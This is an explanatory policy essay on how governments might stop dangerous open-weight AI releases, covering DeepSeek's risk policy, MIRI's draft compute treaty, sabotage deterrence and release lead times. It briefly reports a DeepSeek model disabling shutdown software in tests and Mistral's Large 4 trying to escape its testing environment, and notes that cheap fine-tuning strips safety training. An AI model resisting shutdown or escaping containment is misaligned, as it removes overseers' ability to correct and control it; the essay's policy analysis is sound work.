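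DeepSeek's policy favors safeguards that keep working after publication. If the company judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

For the tests without guardrails, DeepSeek switches off the filters around its hosted service, which brings the tests closer to how outsiders would use the downloaded weights. This is an important step, but the model still has its own training to refuse requests. Fine-tuning can undo that training, so a more demanding test would have DeepSeek's staff undo it before measuring what the model can do.

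The grades measure a model's danger only relative to other models. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 70 at a dangerous skill and the leading hosted models score 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 75 is L2. Once DeepSeek publishes it, a later model that scores 74 is L1 and needs no red-line analysis. If the leading hosted models improve to 90, a score of 82 drops from L3 to L2. Relative grading makes some sense, because a model adds little danger if people can already download a better one. But if several developers followed the same policy, each could publish a model slightly stronger than the last, and the highest score that counts as L1 would keep rising. The red-line analysis is the only part of the policy that could stop this.

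DeepSeek checks its own compliance. An ethics committee of at least seven people supervises the policy and must approve the publication of weights at L2 and above. Its members come from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. These employees can know the model very well, but they work for the company that wants to publish it. With each model, DeepSeek is to publish a statement confirming that it evaluated the model under the policy and giving the main findings and the reasons for its decision.

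Outsiders have some influence. DeepSeek commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI (安远AI) to assess its V4-Pro-0813 model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. Fangcun AI tested V4.1 Flash-1017 without funding or special access from DeepSeek. It found that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests when warned of the shutdown, but in only 2% when told to allow it. Resisting shutdown is close to what DeepSeek's policy calls loss of control. But Fangcun worked through the public interface and finished eight days after the model's release. If outsiders get a future L3 model only after its weights are public, they may show that DeepSeek's margin of safety was too small, but not in time to stop the release.

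## Stopping the training run: two proposals of 2025

A developer that tests its own finished model, as DeepSeek does, already has the weights and could publish them within hours. If an enforcer stops the training run, there are no finished weights to publish. Two proposals from 2025 would have governments act at this stage. One is a treaty that limits the size of training runs, and the other relies on rival states threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Both aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at practically every mental task, and open weights are a side issue in both.

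### A treaty with limits in FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In November 2025 four members of its governance team drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop such development everywhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits:

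| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | no approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | banned |
| Any run above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |

The top limit is a hundredth of the threshold in China's draft export rules. It would have stopped several open-weight models of 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, and because better training methods produce more capability per FLOP. They don't claim that the models it would have stopped were close to superintelligence.

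Before a run in the monitored range, the developer would hand over its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt work it considered safe, such as training for self-driving cars or medicine.

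To enforce limits on FLOP, governments have to know where the chips are. The draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would also track new chips from the factory. Tracking them seems feasible because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and another, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

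| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard it is to find | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | easy | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | probably fairly easy | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | unclear | day 10 |
| 16 | 2 years | hard | year 2 |

Large clusters take up a lot of land, give off heat that satellites can detect and need heavy power lines. Most AI chips are in relatively few facilities, so inspectors could quickly cover most of the world's computing power. That is a big advantage over trying to track down copies of published weights.

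The draft is inconsistent about how long it will take to find small clusters. Its main text gives governments 120 days to locate every cluster above the 16-chip limit, while the appendix forecasts that finding the smallest will take until the second year. This probably matters little at first, since a cluster of 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned level. Smuggled chips are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China, enough for several very large clusters if somebody gathered them in one place.

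Finding the chips is also easier than judging what people do with them. In the August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it would be hard to verify compliance, particularly to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

### Published weights and published research

The draft doesn't forbid developers from publishing the weights of models they trained within the limits. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't prevent people from using older models whose weights are already public. The lower limit on further training is instead meant to prevent large modifications to those models.

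Under that limit, someone could still train Kimi K3 on a further 160 billion tokens before reaching 10²³ FLOP, and on 16 billion without needing approval, by the rule of thumb of six FLOP per active weight per token. Removing a model's safeguards takes much less compute. The researchers who stripped Llama 2-Chat of its safety training spent under $200, enough to rent one H100 for 100 hours at $2 an hour. Reaching 10²² FLOP takes about 2,800 chip-hours on Scher and colleagues' figures. The treaty would therefore make it harder to build a much stronger model on top of K3, but anyone could still make K3 more willing to help with an attack.

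The draft might restrict the use of K3 in another way, because it counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and K3's files take up 1,561, so a cluster of AI chips that could hold the whole model in memory would have to be in a monitored facility. People could still run K3 there, but doing so secretly would be hard. Smaller models, such as the DeepSeek ones that most ARTEX users chose, could still run on unmonitored chips.

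The draft is much stricter about research. It would prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train, and countries could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish it. This is because, as with open weights, nobody can withdraw a training method once it is public, and a good method lets everybody reach the same ability with a smaller training run.

In the United States, this part of the treaty would probably be harder to defend in court than a ban on publishing weights, because a research paper is plainly speech. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Atomic Energy Act, which the government used against *The Progressive*, and note that its constitutionality in such cases remains unresolved. They think governments could monitor the researchers, since the top AI companies employ about 5,000 of them and perhaps only a few hundred are essential.

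### What happens after a violation

A government that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The treaty's Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, could then order an inspection, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions.

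Protective actions include launching cyberattacks on a project, seizing its chips and bombing its data centre. They are a last resort, and a government that takes such action must publicly explain its aims and stop once the threat has ended. Other members agree not to retaliate. Members could also take these measures against countries that never joined the treaty or that left it. Abecassis has since described the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compared it to alliances that former enemies formed against a common threat.

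The procedure is fast for a treaty, but a project with 10,000 H100s could pass the banned level in 1.2 days, before the accused government had to acknowledge the complaint. The draft lets governments skip the earlier steps in an emergency, but it relies mainly on having inspectors on site before a run begins to stop large clusters.

### A threat that would stop the project

The other proposal doesn't need a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, argues that a state trying to build superintelligence would give its rivals good reason to disable the project first. The state might use superintelligence to dominate them, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals could secretly corrupt the training run or physically attack the data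 centre.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that the threat of sabotage alone might deter a project. To keep the arrangement stable, states would need clear rules for escalation, openness about their AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities.

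MAIM is a form of deterrence, but carrying out the threat would also prevent the harm. Fining Alder, the invented laboratory, after it publishes its weights would leave them public, but if a rival state wrecks the training run, there may be no finished weights to publish.

Suppose a project costs a state 2 units to build and would bring it 10. If a rival could ruin the project with probability *p*, the state should build only when (1 − *p*) × 10 is more than 2, so a *p* above 0.8 would deter the state. If *p* is 0.9, a state that misjudged the risk and built anyway would fail nine times out of ten. The rival also has an obvious reason to carry out its threat, so the threat is easier to believe than one of punishment afterwards. The limit on what Alder could pay also no longer matters.

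In practice *p* might be much lower. Developers save checkpoints during training, so a project that loses a week's work can often restart from the last one. A rival might also hold back for fear that sabotage would provoke retaliation, even war. Scher and colleagues want governments to bring chips together in monitored sites partly because the chips would be easier to disable there, which would strengthen the threat of sabotage.

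A state's rivals could have less motive to sabotage a model that it plans to publish, because they would get the same model. A rival that fears only a monopoly might welcome publication. Rivals would still have reason to worry about terrorists using the weights, or about a model that nobody could control. The threat of sabotage could also backfire, because a developer that expected an attack on its data centre might publish its latest checkpoint so that the work would survive.

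### Whether rivals would see the project in time

Plans like MAIM assume that outsiders can detect some level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds an AI smarter than humans. Critics doubt that states could identify the right project to sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals may be unable to observe what they are supposed to deter. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. In April 2025, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* examined what would have to change for the scheme to work.

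The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on this point. A missile launch is unmistakable, and each side knows roughly what the other's weapons can do. A data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one training a harmless model of the same size, and even its operators may not know what the model can do until they test it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make those threats stable. This is a good reason to prepare for MAIM even if one dislikes it. But a state that is willing to act may still not recognise the right training run in time, so the objection about observation stands unless governments also accept some monitoring,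 which MIRI's draft treaty would provide.

An enforcer worried about open release also needs to find out whether the developer will publish the weights, which satellites can't show. That may depend on a few executives who haven't decided yet, or on employees who don't follow the rules. Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 without approval from the company's safety board, so a foreign intelligence service watching Microsoft's data centres would have had little chance of predicting the release.

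### Stopping runs without knowing the release plan

Training a model for open release looks the same from outside as training one whose weights will stay private. An enforcer who stops every large run therefore also blocks many models that nobody would have published. MIRI accepts this because it considers superintelligence dangerous even if its weights stay private, but it is a serious drawback for an enforcer concerned only with open release.

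Suppose a new model would bring 12 units of benefit whether it is hosted or published, but would also do 100 units of harm if published. The enforcer can leave the developer alone, stop the training run, or wait and forbid publication. Suppose also that an order against publication works half the time, and that when it works, the model stays hosted and still brings its full benefit.

| Policy | 20% chance of publication | 60% chance of publication |
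|---|---|---|
| Leave the developer alone | −8 | −48 |
| Forbid publication later | 2 | −18 |
| Stop the training run | 0 | 0 |

With a 20% chance of publication, stopping the run is better than doing nothing, but forbidding publication later is better still if the order works more than 40% of the time. With a 60% chance of publication, the order would have to work more than 80% of the time to be the better choice. Stopping the run therefore makes most sense when the developer will probably publish and the enforcer is unlikely to be able to prevent publication later, for instance because the developer is abroad.

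A developer's past releases give some indication of its plans. Moonshot and DeepSeek usually publish weights, and Anthropic hosts its models. But Alibaba withheld its newest flagship after years of open releases, and Meta planned to publish the successor to a hosted model. Developers would also have a reason to hide their plans if an enforcer treated open and hosted runs differently.

Stopping the run also protects against theft and leaks, a benefit that the table leaves out. A developer that intends to keep its weights private may fail to do so, as Meta did with LLaMA.

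Governments could also use chip monitoring to control the release without stopping the run. The draft treaty already lets inspectors request extra documents before a run in the monitored range, so they could ask for the developer's release plan and make approval conditional on keeping the weights at the site. Inspectors could also limit how fast data leaves the building. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting network speed for a different purpose, to let chips run existing models but not train new ones. At 10 megabits a second, a file as large as K3 would take over 14 days to leave, but the same connection could carry hundreds of thousands of tokens a second, so hosted use could continue almost normally. A determined employee might still carry the weights out on a disk.

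### The cost of watching chips and researchers

One objection is that the treaty would give governments dangerous powers, since it puts AI chips in monitored sites and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that present trends are worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could gain unprecedented power. This is a reasonable answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is a much weaker defence of using the same powers against open weights, because publishing weights usually spreads control over AI.

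Another objection is that a country would gain little by stopping its own runs if others continued. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. A national ban on large runs could therefore delay the open release of a comparably capable model, but probably wouldn't prevent it.

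### Smaller runs with the same ability

A fixed FLOP limit gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues' 2025 report uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. The estimate dates from 2024, so it may be too slow or too fast for current methods. If it still holds, after a little over four years a developer could match the abilities that the draft's 10²⁴ limit allowed at the start with a run below 10²² FLOP, which would need no approval. If the computation fell to a tenth each year, this would take only two years.

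Small clusters would become more dangerous at the same rate. After one year of progress at the 2024 rate, the run that takes 16 H100s two years would take eight months, and after two years of progress it would take 81 days. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as computation. They also worry about sudden advances like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brought a roughly sevenfold saving, equal to about two years' normal progress.

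Distillation is a quicker way to stay under the limit. The draft counts only the computation used to adjust a model's weights, so it doesn't count running a larger model to produce training examples. Fine-tuning an existing model of 30 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of K3's answers, for example, would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual rule. That is less than a fifth of the level that needs approval, and 16 H100s could finish the training in under two days. Inspectors could keep distillation off their list of approved techniques, but the list applies only to runs above 10²² FLOP.

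Open weights make this harder to stop. The provider of a hosted model might notice a customer collecting billions of tokens of answers and cut off the account, but someone with a private copy of K3 can generate as many as their hardware allows. A limit on new training runs therefore works best if governments adopt it before developers publish highly capable models, because each such model can help others train capable models without exceeding the limit.

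The proposal has not kept up with this problem. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), posted in May, restates the November agreement in shorter form. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in a conference version of the paper published in July, still judge that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", though they warn that new AI methods could make it less effective. At the rate of progress they use, a developer in July 2026 could get the same result with roughly half the FLOPs needed in November 2025. They still see no political will for the agreement, so governments that adopted it later would have to lower its limits or allow more capable models than the original draft did.

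## How much warning enforcers get before a release

To stop a release with a court order, a refused licence or a halt to training, a government has to learn about it early enough to act. Lead time is the interval between the first sign of a release and the moment anyone can download the weights. Across the six releases below, it ranged from zero to 264 days.

| Model | First public sign | First hosted access | Weights published | First sign to weights | Hosted access to weights |
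|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 14 February 2019 | none | 5 November 2019 | 264 days | not applicable |
| gpt-oss | 31 March 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 127 days | same day |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7 May 2025 | 2 December 2025 | 2 December 2025 | 209 days | same day |
| Kimi K2.7-Code | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | same day | same day |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days | 11 days |
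| Mistral Large 4 | 16 June 2026 | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 135 days | 23 days |

GPT-2 took so long because OpenAI published it in stages, starting with smaller versions. Commey also gives dates for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers published the weights on the day they announced the models. Commey warns that a few chosen cases can't show how common each pattern is, and that limit also applies to these six.

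### Announcements, hints and rumours

Kimi K3 had the clearest timetable. On 16 July, Moonshot opened the model to users of its apps and programming interface, and its launch post promised the full weights "by July 27, 2026". Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* repeated the plan two days later. With less than two days to go, a countdown on Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) showed 230 people waiting. The weights came out on the day of the deadline, as Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026) confirms.

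But Moonshot had promised only to publish by a certain date, so it could have published a week sooner without breaking its promise. Three days after the launch, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run short of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve some of that demand, which gave Moonshot a reason to publish early. An enforcer who planned to act on 26 July would have risked finding the weights already published.

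Mistral gave a less definite date when it opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October, saying only that the weights would follow at the end of the month. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave the date as 27 October. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, which was 23 days after the preview began.

The earliest known sign of Large 4 was a rumour on 16 June, when an X user, leo (2026), wrote in *SCOOP* that Mistral would release the model "in the coming weeks". The preview came 16 weeks later. leo also said the model could take in 256,000 tokens at once, but the released version can take in up to a million, so either the plans changed or the tip was partly wrong.

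A hint from the developer can be just as vague. In *7th May 2025*, Willison (2025) noted a line at the bottom of a Mistral announcement about "something 'large'" that the company was working on "over the next few weeks", with a pun suggesting that it would be open. If Mistral meant Large 3, the release took nearly seven months, and Mistral (2025) published the weights on the same day it announced the model. Hints like these are enough to justify opening a file on a company, but a government that assigned a team of testers and lawyers to each hint would keep them waiting for months.

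OpenAI lengthened the warning before gpt-oss by delaying its release twice. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said on 31 March 2025 that the company would publish an open-weight model within months. In June he moved the release to later in the summer, and on 11 July, a few days before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests. The Exchange Asia's *Chinese AI Firm Moonshot Launches Open-Source Model Kimi K2* places this second delay shortly after the launch of Kimi K2, a strong open competitor. Given that timing, OpenAI may also have wanted to improve its product, but it did run the safety tests.

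For those tests, OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to find out how dangerous it could become. The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, according to Zhang. The best models on this test came within five points of a human expert's estimated score. OpenAI's report concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. But DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published models that performed about as well, which reduced the marginal risk, and OpenAI went ahead on 5 August. The 25 days between the second delay and the release were useful for testing, and OpenAI alone decided how long that period would last.

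Other releases come with no preview. Moonshot offered Kimi K2.7-Code through its programming interface and published the weights on the same day, as Digital Applied (2026) reported. Mistral did the same with Medium 3.5 in spring 2026, according to heise's *Mistral AI*. In December 2023, Mistral posted the torrent for Mixtral 8x7B before it had published any description of the model.

Moonshot gave 11 days' notice of K3 but none of another model five weeks earlier. One plausible reason is that a model as large as K3 needs new software before other companies can host it. Moonshot said it was using the interval to work out technical details with hosting partners and maintainers of open-source tools. If that is the main reason for advance notice, it will be more common for the largest models, and small models with a dangerous speciality will tend to be released without notice.

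### What the developer knows first

By the time a preview opens, the developer has usually known about the model for months. Moonshot wrote that late in K3's development, an early version did most of the team's work on speeding up chip software. Moonshot's staff were therefore relying on K3 before outsiders could try it.

| Sign | Who can see it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run starts | developer, data-centre operator, perhaps an intelligence service | what the model will be able to do, and whether anyone will publish it |
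| Internal tests find a dangerous ability | developer and invited testers | whether the release will go ahead |
| Hosting partners receive technical details | partners and software maintainers | the exact date |
| A hosted preview opens | everyone | how good the final version will be |
| A countdown page appears | everyone | whether the developer will publish early |

The earliest signs of a release are visible to the fewest people and are the weakest evidence that the weights will be published. An intelligence service might notice Mistral's training run. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reports that the run used 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips in the company's own European data centres. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a reasonable guess for that generation, the cluster would need about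 30 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The service might therefore have a month or more of warning before the preview, but it could not tell from the run whether Mistral would publish the weights.

Partners are a more promising source of warning. Moonshot, for example, had prepared vLLM code to release alongside K3. The people who receive such code know that weights are coming, and a government on good terms with them might hear about a release before the public does. But they might share less once they realised that their tips led to bans.

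### The preview is not the finished model

An enforcer who tests a preview may be testing a weaker model than the one the developer later publishes. Mistral opened the Large 4 preview while the model's reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on practice tasks, was "still in flight", as the company put it in ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three more weeks of this training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work done through the command line, from 28% to 41%.

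Hacking draws on many of the skills that Terminal-Bench measures, but the benchmark isn't a test of danger. Suppose a government would block any model that scored above 35% on a test of some dangerous ability, and that this ability improved as fast as Large 4's programming did. The preview would score seven points below the limit and the published model six points above it. The government could demand to test the final version, but that may exist only for the last few days before release. Or it could add a safety margin by treating any preview score above 22% as a warning, though that would also flag many models that never reach 35%.

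Mistral reported that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but fine-tuning a downloaded copy can remove this safeguard. Before the release, the company gave cybersecurity experts and government authorities access to a version with fewer restrictions. Mistral says ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing open and closed models.

Those testers could have learned a lot. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to get out of its testing environment, but that the company had expected this and prevented it. Mistral also conceded that the model could make real attacks easier. None of the reports mentions an authority with the power to hold the weights back. After the weights were released, CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* quoted Stock acknowledging that "it's impossible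 to contain access". He considered this a risk but also an advantage, because nobody can cut users off.

### The official clocks

Three sets of rules give a rough idea of how long governments expect to need.

| Procedure | Length | Starts when | Effect on an open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | up to 2 weeks | the developer meets the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or learns that it will | informs the European Commission |
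| US voluntary review | up to 30 days | the developer gives officials access | none, since open models are excluded |
| Chinese technology licence | up to 45 business days | the developer applies | can block an export, but open-source releases may get automatic approval |

The EU's deadline for notifying the Commission could fall after a release. If a model followed K3's timetable from the day it crossed the threshold, and its developer notified the Commission two weeks after crossing, the notice would arrive three days after the weights came out. On Large 4's timetable, the notice would arrive nine days before the release.

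The Act is stricter than this example suggests, because the two weeks begin as soon as the developer learns that its model will cross the threshold. A company that has reserved 3,800 chips for a month would almost certainly know this in advance. If Mistral had planned from the start to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days and had opened the preview when it did, it would have had to give notice at least 39 days before releasing the weights.

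As news.at points out, it is unclear from the company's documents whether Large 4 crossed the threshold. With 52 billion weights active for each token, it would cross it after about 32 trillion training tokens, a plausible amount for a model of this kind. This matters because the EU exempts freely licensed models from some of its rules unless the models pose systemic risk.

A notice doesn't oblige the developer to delay the release. The Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. Once the weights are published, the developer could comply only by removing the pages where it hosts them.

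The US review allows more time for testing. According to TechCentral, OpenAI showed officials its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities before launching the model to vetted partners. Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but disliked "the government picking the customers". If the review covered open models, officials who needed another week would have to ask for it before the weights were uploaded.

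Published evaluations suggest that a thorough government test takes weeks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek V3.1 in September 2025, about six weeks after the model's release. The UK's AI Security Institute published its findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro in July 2026, and that model was on sale by the end of April. These intervals include writing and waiting in a queue, so the testing itself took less time. Fangcun AI's test of another DeepSeek model took at most eight days.

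A dangerous model should also take less time to test than a safe one. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If a model plans a working attack on the second day of testing, the tester can stop and write to the minister. Only a clean result requires the full programme of tests, and it still leaves some doubt.

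### Subtracting the steps from three weeks

Suppose a developer opens a preview and says it will publish the weights in 21 days. Before then, the enforcer has to notice the preview and assign people to it, test the model, decide what to do, and get an order to the developer. The table gives three scenarios for how many days these steps take. The testing times are Fangcun's eight days, a middle guess of 14, and the American limit of 30. An order can take as little as a day, as it did in Seattle and Wisconsin once someone had sued. The other figures are assumptions.

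| Step | Fast | Moderate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the preview and assign testers | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Test the model | 8 | 14 | 30 |
| Decide | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Get an order to the developer | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 20 | 43 |
| Left of a 21-day preview | 9 | 1 | −22 |
| Left of K3's 11 days | −1 | −9 | −32 |

Three weeks' warning is enough for the fast enforcer and barely enough for the moderate one. On K3's timetable, even the fast enforcer would finish a day late. If a release has no preview, the enforcer gets no warning unless it has some earlier source.

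Officials could easily need longer than two or seven days to decide whether to restrict a release. Zhang notes that governments have recognised restricting a public release as one of the strongest safeguards available but have no clear procedure for doing it. Two or seven days is reasonable if officials already know who decides, under what law and on what evidence, but they may well need months if they have to settle those questions for the first time while a developer and its customers lobby them.

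The moderate enforcer might save two or three days if lawyers drafted the papers while testers worked. A more drastic change would be to ask for a temporary ban first and test the model afterwards. The fast enforcer would then need only four days and could have stopped K3 with a week to spare. But it would be asking a judge to block a publication on suspicion, and if it did this for every preview, most of the models it delayed would be harmless.

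Unless a licensing rule makes developers wait, the length of the preview decides what an enforcer can do, and the developer chooses it.

Even an enforcer who can't stop a release can use the time before it to help defenders repair flaws found with the hosted version. In July 2026 the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to pass reports of flaws found with AI to the people who run government systems and critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures for how quickly anyone repairs those flaws.

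At the baseline rates in Commey's model, a selected defender has about a 14% chance of putting protection in place within 23 days and before a sophisticated attacker gets an equivalent model. Within K3's 11 days, the chance is about 7%. These rates are illustrative, and a prepared organisation could do much better, but most defenders would still be working on protection when the weights came out.

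### Closed models as an earlier warning

Open-weight models have tended to reach a given level of ability some months after closed ones. So when a closed model gains a dangerous new skill, enforcers know that an open-weight model may soon have it too, and they know this well before any developer announces a release.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by about four months. It combines results from many tests into a single index, finds when a closed model first reached a given score, and measures how long it took an open-weight model to match it. Zhang cites an older Epoch estimate of six months to a year. The two estimates may not measure exactly the same thing, so the lag hasn't necessarily shrunk by that much.

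The AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months covers only cyberattack tasks, and the newer figures depend heavily on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The institute had found a lag of six to ten months in tests between January and September 2025, but Commey points out that those tests were internal, with no public breakdown by model. The evidence on long attacks comes from a handful of simulated networks, and the institute considers it weaker than the results from its 70 shorter tasks.

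For cyberattacks I would give more weight to the institute's figure, since a general index can miss a model that is much better at some tasks than others. Mistral published results from a test of finding, reproducing and repairing memory flaws in software, in which Z.AI's GLM-5.3 scored 29% and the lighter GLM-5.3 Flash scored 74%. A general ranking would not have predicted that the lighter model would do so much better.

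Claude Fable 5, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed the US government, launched on 9 June 2026. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would arrive between early October 2026 and early January 2027. Even the slow enforcer, who needs 43 days, would have time to design the tests, settle who decides and write to the companies that run vulnerable systems.

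But an enforcer couldn't get an order against anyone, because the forecast doesn't identify which developer will close the gap or whether that developer will publish its weights. Moonshot ranked K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of the other models it had tested. That ranking helps narrow the list of candidates, though a developer's comparison of its own model is also advertising.

The lag also doesn't measure cost. The institute estimated that one simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker who can make 70 attempts with a weaker model for the price of one with the best may not need to wait for the gap to close, in which case the danger arrives before the lag has passed.

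### Releases that give almost no warning

All of this assumes that the developer chooses to publish the weights and announces the release in advance. A thief who copies a hosted model's weights gives no such notice. The developer may detect the intrusion, but the weights can be copied in minutes or hours and shared by torrent before anyone works out what was taken. Enforcers then have only as long as the thief waits before publishing, and an order against the developer is useless because the developer never wanted the release.

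Only measures already in force can help against leaks like that of LLaMA and unapproved releases like that of WizardLM-2. These include security rules for the computers that hold the weights, limits on how many people can copy them, and alarms on large transfers. An enforcer would have to impose such measures on developers of hosted models too, including those that have never published anything.

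A sudden change of plan falls in between. A company that has hosted a model for a year could publish it the day after a failed funding round, a takeover or a competitor's release. Executives might know a few days ahead, but outsiders would have no warning. The enforcer would have had a year to test the hosted version, though, so it would only have to decide and issue the order. An enforcer that tested every highly capable hosted model as if its weights might leak tomorrow would have an answer ready in all of these cases, but many of the tests would turn out to be unnecessary.

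### Would a duty to give notice help?

A government could require developers to give, say, 30 days' notice before they publish the weights of a highly capable model. If developers complied, enforcers would get 30 days' warning, compared with 11 for K3 and none for K2.7-Code. The cost seems modest for companies that already run previews, since they can sell hosted access while they wait. Mistral chose to wait 23 days and used the time to improve its model. The cost is higher for a small developer with too few chips to serve customers, because it earns little until others can run its model.

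But a laboratory that gives notice also shows the enforcer whom to stop. Alder, the invented laboratory, would gain $500 million from a release and faces an expected penalty of $320 million for publishing illegally. If Alder gives notice, it gains the $500 million only if the enforcer doesn't block the release. If it publishes without notice, it gains the $500 million but risks the penalty. Giving notice is the better choice as long as Alder puts the chance of a block below 64%, because at 64% the expected loss from a block (0.64 × $500 million) equals the expected penalty of $320 million.

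A laboratory with an ordinary model would therefore comply. A laboratory whose own tests had found something alarming might expect enforcers to block the release, and so publish at once without giving notice. A duty to give notice would give enforcers more warning of most releases but could give them less warning of the few that matter most, unless the penalty for skipping the notice were much heavier than the penalty for other offences. The rule would also give laboratories an incentive to rush releases out before it took effect, as China's draft did.

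The details of a notice rule would affect how developers respond to it. A confidential notice gives competitors no reason to hurry out their own models. If the duty to give notice applied only to models with a public preview, developers would have a reason to skip the preview, and outsiders would lose their main chance to test a model before release.

For the largest models, the EU rule in effect requires notice at the start of training. This avoids much of the problem, because Alder would gain little by rushing to publish a half-trained model. It would also give the slow enforcer its 43 days. But nobody can test the finished model at that stage, and the developer may not have decided whether to publish it. A second notice when the developer makes that decision would help with both problems, though it would again tempt the developer to publish first.
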